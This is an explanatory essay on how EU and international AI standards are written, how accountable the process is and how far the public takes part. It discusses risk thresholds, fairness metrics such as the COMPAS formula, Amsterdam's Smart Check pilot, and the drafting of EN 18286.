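# Public participation and accountability in AI safety standards

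## What AI standards do and what accountability means

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for a product, system or organisation. Standards cover plugs, medical devices, food safety and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some are very detailed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) cites the American federal standard for child car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummy's clothes. Others only define terms or describe how an organisation should run itself.

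AI standards have drawn attention from outside engineering because the laws they support are so broad. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to reduce the risks of certain systems to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level. The people who write standards, codes and audit methods decide much of what counts as acceptable, and many of them work in industry. Public participation means that consumer groups, trade unions, rights organisations, users and other people affected by a system also help write these documents. Accountability concerns what happens when somebody has to answer for the result.

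### Laws, standards, codes and company policies

Unlike a law, a standard is not binding by itself. Companies follow it by choice, or because a law, a customer or a court gives them a reason to. *Role of Standards* (2024), published by NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, explains that "shall" in a standard introduces a requirement while "should" introduces only a guideline, and that guidelines do not amount to a compliance regime.

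The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, have worked together on AI standards since 2017. The IEEE, an engineers' association with a broader membership, writes its own AI standards, some of which compete with those of ISO and IEC. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework after several open calls for comment. In Europe, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft AI standards. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body, such as France's AFNOR or Britain's BSI, which remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit.

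The European documents differ from the others in their link to the law. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission has requested such standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Its officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. The EU's Court of Justice nonetheless regards harmonised standards as part of EU law.

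If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists the possible grounds: the bodies declined the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. The Commission must also not have cited a suitable harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, nor expect to do so within a reasonable period. It must consult an advisory forum while drafting the specifications and repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

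A code of practice is a voluntary document, drafted under a regulator's supervision, that shows how to meet legal duties. The Commission has endorsed one for general-purpose AI models, the large models that can serve many uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, notes that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, the legal advantage that comes with a harmonised standard. A company's own safety policy is even less tied to the law. The company writes it, interprets it and can change it, unless a law or contract prevents that.

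ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The European Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system in the AI Act, and asked for a new standard. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe anyway. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, says they do not intend it for harmonisation under the Act, so a certificate for it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

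### How "acceptable" risk becomes something to test

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs a risk management system, because employment is one of the areas in which the Act treats AI as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the company (the "provider", in the Act's vocabulary) must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, update this assessment with what it learns once the system is on the market, and adopt measures against the risks. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't specify who makes that judgment or on what scale. Testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but Article 9 doesn't set a number for these either.

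JTC 21 responded with a draft, prEN 18228, published for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as having two components, the probability of harm and its severity. The draft then divides the legal phrase into separate tasks, with clauses on management's policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk, the criteria themselves, the test plan, controls, evaluating each remaining risk and then the overall remainder, and collecting information after the sale. The resulting records make up a "risk management file".

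Before the hiring software is tested, the company might write down that the software's rate of wrongly rejecting qualified applicants may differ between men and women by at most three percentage points, and record its evidence for choosing that limit (all figures here are invented). Testers then find a gap of five points. Developers change the training data, and testers measure again and find a gap of two points. An auditor can then check whether the criterion existed before the test, whether the test measured it, and whether the result met it.

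The auditor cannot tell from the draft whether three points was the right limit. CEN-CENELEC state in the scope that the document requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". There are decent reasons for this. A single limit would hardly suit both a hiring tool and a border-control system, and NTIA observes that standards without thresholds adapt more easily to future change. But NTIA also concludes that governments, the public and downstream users cannot take compliance with such a standard as proof of acceptable risk management. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the same draft, includes an annex on setting criteria where a system interferes with fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", meaning that it contains guidance and no requirements.

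Once a harmonised standard is finished, the European Commission assesses it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof to public authorities. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", in the wording reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a provider can see which requirements it must show it meets some other way. The Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which distinguishes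 them from codes of practice, but Article 41 attaches the same presumption to common specifications.

Because the draft leaves the limit to the provider, a company could choose its own criterion, meet it, and have the authorities presume that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is not yet the law. The Commission may refuse to cite the standard, the text may change, and a regulator could still challenge a criterion as unreasonable. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that compliance would not necessarily clear a company later found to have discriminated. Even so, setting the limit means judging how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and as things stand the company that sells the product makes that judgment first.

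### Standards that bind through contracts, procurement or courts

Most AI standards have no such legal mechanism and acquire force indirectly. A customer can write a standard into a contract, and a government can refuse to buy from suppliers who do not follow it. A court may treat a standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, which gives companies a motive to comply before anyone sues. Regulators can also make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in their rules, as the US workplace-safety agency does with standards from the American National Standards Institute.

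The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this with medicine. Medical standards also involve hard value judgments, but they are only one part of the system. Agencies approve drugs before sale, and expert witnesses in malpractice trials help the court decide what care would have been reasonable. An AI standard without a regulator or a court behind it lacks those supports. How a standard becomes binding also affects who gets a say. When it binds through a contract, the buyer and the seller decide whether to use it, and the job applicant whom the software ranks has no part in that decision.

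### The AI Act's timetable

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date the Omnibus came into force; Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives its number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postponed the duties to two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists them, include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control.
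- **2 August 2028** for AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party assessment (Annex I of the Act).

The "Annex III organisations" are four EU-funded bodies that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standard-setting. They are named after a different Annex III, the one in the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation.

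Other parts of the Act already apply. According to *Article 113*, the first bans took effect in February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025. The Act also exempts many older systems. Hiring software on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

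The European Parliament and Council cited late standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with late common specifications, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Delays in private committees therefore helped to postpone a public law. In June 2026, the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) listed a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. That is eight months before the first deadline, which still leaves little margin because the Commission's assessment comes after publication.

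### Two yardsticks: accountability and participation

"Accountability" is often used as a general word of praise, but the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly in his 2007 article "Analysing and Assessing Accountability", as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The definition is useful because any of these parts can be missing. A company that publishes a long safety report has explained itself, but if nobody can question the report or act on it, the company has been transparent without being accountable in this sense.

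In the hiring example, the provider is the actor and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, is a forum. It can demand documents and find a breach, which may lead to fines. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through that authority where their work requires it, but applicants do not have this right. Standard-setters such as CEN and CENELEC are also actors. Regulators could question the companies that follow a standard even if no forum could question CEN and CENELEC about the limits they set in it.

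The yardstick for participation dates from 1969, when Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in its urban programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". Its eight rungs are ordered by how much power citizens hold. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people round or to "cure" them of their complaints. Arnstein did not count these as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. On these rungs people receive information, give opinions or may advise from a few seats on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens share decisions or make them only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

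On Arnstein's ladder, a newsletter about draft standards counts as informing, and an invitation to comment on a draft counts as consultation. A committee seat without a vote is roughly placation, and partnership would need something like a share of the votes. Arnstein conceded that the ladder simplifies, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only power, so a high rung does not prove that a standard is good, and a well-run consultation may improve a text more than a badly informed vote.

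### Arguments for and against participation

One argument for public participation is that people affected by AI systems notice harms that developers miss, such as software rejecting an applicant because of a gap in employment for illness. A second is that standards can involve value judgments, which require legitimacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that an industry-led model has the right incentives, understanding or legitimacy to make these judgments, and asks whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical, legal or moral matter. NTIA cites a similar point from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American rights group, that a standard for auditing bias may have to specify how much variation across race or gender still counts as unbiased. A third argument is based on rights. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, and the people who hold those rights have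 a claim to be heard before a committee or a company decides how much interference with those rights is acceptable. NTIA accordingly wants governments to encourage participation by people whom AI systems affect involuntarily.

One objection to wider participation is delay. NTIA reports that an ISO/IEC standard already takes about three years from proposal to publication, and every additional group brings comments that somebody must answer. The worry is fair, but the European standards ran late in a system led by industry, so their lateness is weak evidence against wider participation. Expertise is a harder problem. Drafting takes technical skill, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that people who have it usually work in industry already. That skill matters much more for deciding how to measure an error rate than for deciding how large an error rate people should have to accept. The last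 objection is capture. Opening a process tends to help whoever can pay staff to attend, which may mean a well-funded lobby rather than the people most affected. The institute's example is food safety, where richer countries had the resources to lead the international standards and poorer exporters found the costs harder to bear. This is a serious objection to opening a process without funding participation, though a closed committee can also be captured by the firms already inside.

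## What technical tests can and cannot settle

The case for leaving AI standards to engineers depends on how much measurement can settle. Many researchers think current rules rely too heavily on measurement. They call AI risk "sociotechnical", meaning that it arises from a system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it, and conclude that technical methods alone cannot deal with it.

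That conclusion combines two claims. The first, about evidence, is that a test of a model can leave out the conditions in which people get hurt, although better tests could in principle include them. The second, about values, is that somebody must still decide how much error or unequal treatment to accept, even after a perfect test. Writers on the subject often shift from one claim to the other, although wider tests would help only with missing evidence, and people who disagree about how much to accept need a fair way of deciding.

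### Accidents without a faulty part

Engineers who build aircraft and other dangerous machinery met this problem long before AI. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers, procedures and regulators as well as its software. An individual part is reliable if it does what its specification says. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her seven lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

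*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two examples in which accuracy alone does not determine safety. Greater accuracy makes a face recognition system more dangerous if the people using it want to persecute a minority. Weather models make many mistakes, but aviation tolerates them because live measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

The 2022 paper draws on accident reports. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, and that the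 design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. If the specification leaves out crossing trucks, the software can pass every test based on it and still drive into one. The car lacked a control, such as a device that keeps drivers attentive or a limit on where they can switch Autopilot on.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. Press coverage focused on the driver. The NTSB named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to relax when the automation seemed to work.

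Leveson's method is to ask which constraints should have kept the system out of a dangerous state, and who had the job of enforcing them. The people and bodies with that job, from lawmakers and regulators down to managers and operators, form what system safety calls the control structure. Whoever controls a process needs four things:

- a goal that includes the safety constraints;
- the power to change what happens;
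- feedback about the current state;
- a model of how the process behaves.

Dobbe applies this list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Officials acted on illegitimate inputs, they had no safeguards, and their picture of the process left out what a false accusation does to a household. If they had counted a family's ruin as an accident to prevent, they would have had a reason to require a proper appeal first. Hazard analysis therefore begins with a choice about which losses count, and the families could have named one that the officials left out. For this reason, Dobbe wants vulnerable people to take part when engineers and managers design these controls.

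The accident reports show that missing controls can kill people, but not how often missing controls matter more than faulty parts, because investigators examine each case after the fact. Tesla's vision software was clearly a technical problem. Dobbe also concedes that AI's flexibility makes it hard to model the process well. Still, the approach explains why testing a system once before sale cannot be enough. Jens Rasmussen, another safety researcher, found that safety defences tend to decay in use, particularly under pressure to cut costs.

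### Five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar view from within computer science. Programmers use abstraction to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. Researchers on "fair" machine learning had used it to treat fairness as a property of a model. The paper argues that fairness is a property of the larger system that contains the model, such as a court or a labour market. It describes five traps that follow from overlooking this, mostly with examples from American bail hearings, where a tool estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date before a judge decides on release.

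The **framing trap** is the mistake of leaving out part of the system that has to be fair. A supplier may guarantee that its tool treats two racial groups alike, but outcomes can still be unequal if judges follow its advice more often for one group than for the other. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 100 out of 1,000 defendants in each group, and judges overrule 50 of those recommendations in one group and 10 in the other. The court then detains 50 people from the first group and 90 from the second.

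The **portability trap** is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers prize reusable code, and the same kind of classifier can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. But what people consider unfair can differ even between two court districts. Selbst and colleagues compare this trap to the failure of French light bulbs and generators in West Africa, which the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for its electricity.

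A new tool also changes the behaviour of the people around it, and ignoring this is the **ripple effect trap**. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company supplies it. There are at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people locked up. A risk score used at sentencing puts a number only on the last of these, by estimating how dangerous somebody is, and this may lead judges to give it more weight.

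The **solutionism trap** is assuming that the answer must involve technology. Selbst and colleagues ask whether "failure to appear" in court is often a proxy for being poor. If it is, a court might achieve more by paying bus fares than by buying a more accurate prediction tool.

Researchers can still test the matter despite these four traps. They could try the tool with real judges in one district, record whom the judges detain, and compare the result with a district that pays bus fares. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model every social factor, and suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element.

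The **formalism trap** is harder to escape. Designers fall into it when they mistake a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Under the "80% rule," American regulators look for discrimination in hiring if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Researchers turned this ratio into a formal measure of bias, but in law a low ratio is only the start of a case. The employer can argue that the selection test is job-related and necessary, and the other side can respond that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Motive also matters, because firing someone is illegal if the reason is race but may be legal if the reason is something else. A measure of outcomes can't distinguish these cases.

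### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Even people who agree to use numbers may find that their numbers conflict. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between racial groups. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Both sides could be right, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 with a short formula:

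FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols refer to one group of people at a time:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags.

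The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

If 70% of flags are correct in each of two groups (PPV = 0.7) and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders in each (FNR = 0.3), the last two factors in the formula multiply to 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.3 for both groups. If half of group A reoffends, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the group's false positive rate is 30%. If a fifth of group B reoffends, p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the group's false positive rate is 7.5%.

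| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| – correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| – missed | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| – wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| – correctly left alone | 350 | 740 |
| All flagged people | 500 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 30% | 7.5% |

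Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group, which was roughly Northpointe's defence. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint.

Suppose the court requires equal false positive rates. It could flag more people in group B. If the tool still caught 140 reoffenders there and wrongly flagged 240 of the other 800 people, the false positive rate would be 30% in both groups, but only 37% of the flags in group B would be correct. The court could instead flag fewer people in group A. To match group B's original rate of 7.5% while keeping 70% of flags correct, it could flag only 125 people in group A, and it would miss more than 400 of the 500 reoffenders there.

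A better tool reduces these drawbacks but doesn't end the conflict. If it reached a false positive rate of 7.5% in group A and still missed only 30% of reoffenders there, about 90% of its flags would be correct in that group, against 70% in group B. The measures can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool flags no one wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. Outside special cases such as perfect prediction and equal base rates, no risk score can meet three conditions at once: a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and non-reoffenders do too.

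Choosing between the measures means deciding which mistakes matter more. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the false positive rate, a future victim cares about the false negative rate, and a judge interpreting a flag cares about how often flags are right. Selbst and colleagues point out that the balance changes with the setting. A false positive in criminal justice can keep somebody in jail, whereas in hiring it means the employer conducts an unnecessary interview, and a false negative ends an applicant's chances. A court can use mathematics to work out the consequences of each choice, but not to decide which consequences are worse.

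The formula also treats the base rate as a fact, but courts have records of arrests and convictions, not direct observations of crime. Dobbe describes how heavier policing of a neighbourhood produces more arrests, which then become data for the next model. If police watch group A more closely, some of its "correct" flags refer to conduct that would have gone unrecorded in group B. Recalculating from the same records will not reveal this.

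### Smart Check and the value of a field trial

Amsterdam offers a rare look at a government that tried to follow the advice on responsible AI. In 2021 the city began developing Smart Check, a model for spotting possible fraud in welfare applications. It had good reason to be cautious, both because of the childcare scandal and because of Rotterdam, where, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

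*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025), published in MIT Technology Review, came out of a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city responded to a public records request by releasing several versions of its welfare model, along with data on how the model had scored real applicants.

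Smart Check was an alternative to picking applications for review at random. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* explains that it combined municipal records on addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims into a risk score, and flagged high-scoring applications for investigation. After tests showed biased results, Amsterdam revised the model and then tried it on live applications. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. The Pulitzer Center adds that the city found it "still not fair and effective".

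The Smart Check pilot was itself a test, and it worked fairly well. It exposed a problem that the revision had not solved, and the city stopped before making Smart Check a permanent part of its welfare system. Correcting bias in development did not carry over to real applicants. This is a reason for scepticism about metrics, but it supports trials under real conditions, with a real possibility of stopping, at least as strongly. One model in one city also can't show that a fair version is impossible.

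In the text that 1619 Education reproduces, two men, de Koning and de Zwart, still disagreed over values. De Koning regarded Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart saw a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. A better pilot result would have strengthened de Koning's case but would hardly have changed de Zwart's view, because his objection was not about the size of the error rate.

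Many benefit recipients seem to share that objection. The Max Planck Society describes a study of their views on AI in welfare decisions, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development. Distrust does not prove that a system is unfair, and people may reject an accurate model because of earlier scandals. But a city that measures only error rates would not learn that its residents reject any use of AI in these decisions.

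WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, built the TRIED benchmark to assess whether tools for detecting AI-generated media work in real conditions. WITNESS reports that detectors which do well in controlled tests fail on the compressed, re-shared, low-bandwidth files that journalists and human rights workers often have to judge. Testers can largely address this by technical means, compressing and re-sharing their samples before measuring accuracy. But they need to know what kinds of files people in the field receive, and they are more likely to learn this from the field than from a laboratory.

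Conversations with chatbots cause a similar problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University discusses reports of harm to users' mental and physical health. Developers put up guardrails against certain outputs, but very long conversations wear down the model's safety training, and a test made of single questions would miss this. The essay compares the problem with car safety, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it.

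### The same conflict inside European standards

European standard-setters face both problems, and the rules for assessing their work push them towards what a laboratory can test. Before citing a draft harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the European Commission reviews it against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not "an economic operator and its competence or resources". In EU product law, an economic operator is a company that makes, imports or sells the product.

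If standards are to protect the public, much of their content should be testable. A cited standard gives a company a legal advantage in every member state, so laboratories in Lisbon and Helsinki should reach the same verdict on the same product. Regulators also need to prove a breach before they can act against a company, and requirements that nobody can measure tend to favour companies with good lawyers. If a standard told providers only to "consider the social context", a company could comply by writing a paragraph about it, and no inspector could show that the paragraph was inadequate.

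A drawback of the product criterion is that some of the controls that system safety relies on fall outside the product. A standard could easily require a self-driving car to sound an alarm when the driver looks away. The criterion makes it harder to require the company to employ enough supervisors to notice drivers becoming complacent, although the NTSB criticised Uber for that kind of failure. Dobbe argues that product safety standards concentrate on technical measures and will never be enough alone, and that organisations and authorities should prepare additional ones.

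In practice the criterion is not an absolute ban. The Commission also asked for a standard on quality management, which covers how a provider runs itself. WITNESS notes that this was the first of the requested AI Act standards to appear, in July 2026. But it applies to companies that provide AI systems, and in the bail example the unequal treatment came from the judges.

The draft on risk management is also hard to reconcile with the rule against arbitrary choices, because it leaves the limit of acceptable risk to the provider. JTC 21's planned standard on bias seems to leave much of the choice to companies too. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the working draft had not yet appeared and quoted the standard's scope. The standard is to define measures and requirements for bias in AI systems, including "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their specification of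 the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a city.

The phrase has a sensible engineering purpose. Some statistical differences are useful, as when a medical model treats men and women differently because a disease affects them differently, and a specification has to separate these from the ones to remove. But the only parties in the sentence are the seller and the customer, not the job applicant or welfare recipient who is harmed by the system's errors. A company in Northpointe's position could specify equal predictive value, confirm it by testing, and regard the difference in false positives as something it had never promised to avoid.

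However, the scope uses the word "includes" and places the work "in the context of the AI Act", which covers risks to fundamental rights whether or not a provider cares about them. Later drafts may settle the point. If they don't, they should at least require a provider to publish which measure of fairness it chose and the results the other measures would have given. Testers can calculate all the measures from the same table of counts, so this rule would satisfy the demand for reproducible tests.

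An inspector can also check organisational controls, such as whether a wrongly flagged person has a way to appeal, how many days an answer takes, and whether a named employee has the power to switch the system off. Sociotechnical requirements can therefore be specific. Courts can also enforce the law without measurements such as an error rate. In 2020, as Dobbe recounts, a court in The Hague used the European Convention on Human Rights to strike down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, because the legislation gave no information about which objective facts could justify the conclusion that somebody posed a higher risk.

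### Dangerous capabilities and the decision to accept them

Technical tests are most useful where a model might help somebody attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. People cannot settle at a public meeting whether a model can exploit a software flaw, because somebody has to give it the flaw and watch what it does. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute is mostly critical of governing AI through its models, but it fairly presents the case for doing so. Supporters argue that intervening when a developer trains or releases a model can reduce the risk from everything people later do with it, particularly deliberate misuse. Some also hold that certain outputs are harmful in themselves, so developers can prevent them most efficiently at the source.

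Britain's AI Security Institute has developed this reasoning in its work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. One type is the inability argument. If testers can show that a model cannot do a dangerous task, its users' intentions and its developer's incentives no longer matter for that danger. This seems to be an exception to Dobbe's view, taken from Leveson, that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without its context.

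The exception is narrow because the argument fails once a model acquires the capability, and it is hard to be sure that a model lacks it. A model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly. Dobbe quotes the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, by 96 experts, which concluded that existing assessments often miss hazards and overestimate or underestimate capabilities because "test conditions differ from the real world".

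The Knight essay also objects that people who start from a dangerous capability and then look for paths to harm have the order wrong, and should begin with the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities concentrated on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but the deaths of nearly 1,400 people also resulted from hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure. Better services would have saved lives, but New Orleans still needed levees that hold, which only engineers could test. Beginning with harms also works less well for a weapon that nobody has used yet, because there are no past cases to study.

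Measuring a danger does not settle whether to accept it. Suppose novices complete a hazardous laboratory step 5% of the time with ordinary internet access and 8% of the time with a model's help (again, invented figures). Careful testers can narrow the uncertainty around that increase of three percentage points. Whether the increase is too large depends on how many people would try, how much damage one success could do, and what benefits the public would lose if the developer held the model back. Evidence can inform each of these, but someone must still judge whether to accept risks to people who never agreed to them, and expertise in biology gives nobody special authority to make that judgment.

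The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count. At a Stanford meeting that November, Lazar said that the best hope for setting goals such as "safety" is to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). On this view, engineers still have a large role, but their results cannot set the goal.

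The workshop also heard an argument for inclusion from technical AI safety. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine pursuing a target that covers only some of the things a person cares about eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for that person. This happens because the machine takes resources from whatever the target leaves out. For example, a benefits office might spend ten staff hours a day on quick decisions, ten on catching fraud and ten on hearing appeals. A program that gets credit only for speed and catching fraud would move the appeal hours to the other two tasks.

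Hadfield-Menell then replaced the one person with several concerns with several people who each have one. The mathematics stays the same, and the people whose concern is missing from the target end up worse off than before. If this holds for real systems, leaving a group out of the target is a safety problem as well as an injustice. Members of the audience questioned whether it does, because the proof assumes the concerns are independent. For example, if unheard appeals soon piled up and slowed every decision, even a program optimizing only for speed would benefit from keeping some appeal hours.

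## How a European AI standard is written

A group can try to get a missing concern added to a draft standard at several points, but its chances shrink as the draft advances. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete the whole procedure, from the European Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal. It sets out how a provider should organise itself to comply with the Act, including procedures for testing systems, handling data and reporting serious incidents.

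| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can do | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after member states vote | Lobby the Commission or a government | May 2023, new version in 2025 |
| Acceptance | National standards bodies | Lobby a national body | After the 2023 request |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Join a national committee or work through an Annex III organisation | October 2024 to October 2025 |
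| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Send comments | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Resolution of comments | Experts in the working group | Follow up through a national committee | First half of 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Lobby a national body | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Write to the Commission | October 2026 |
| Formal objection | The Commission | Press a government or the European Parliament to object | Possible now |

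### The request and its acceptance

The Commission adopted its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The European Commission (2023) explained in the request that work had to begin early to lay the technical groundwork for the Act. But this meant drafters had to write standards for a law whose text was still changing. In 2025 the Commission repealed the request and issued a new one that matched the final Act.

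The request fixes the subjects that the standards must cover, and representatives of the member states vote on it. A trade union that wants a standard on another subject therefore has to reach the Commission or a government before drafting begins. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission says that it also consults the Annex III organisations directly before it submits a request. Other groups can watch for drafts through a notification system that the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation created for interested parties. The Commission used this system to circulate its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215 on a standardisation request*.

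The request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report to the Commission every six months on their progress, including how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of small firms and societal groups. This reporting helps outsiders only if the Commission acts on it.

CEN and CENELEC could have refused this request, but they accepted it. Under a 2022 amendment to the standardisation regulation, only representatives of the national standards bodies can decide whether to accept a request, start the projects it needs, and adopt the finished standards. The Annex III organisations can argue about these decisions but can't vote on them.

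### Drafting in the working groups

JTC 21 divides its work among five working groups. Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", wrote EN 18286 after the project was approved in October 2024. The group's convenor comes from SBS, the Annex III organisation for small firms. ANEC, the Annex III organisation for consumers, has experts in every working group. It contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

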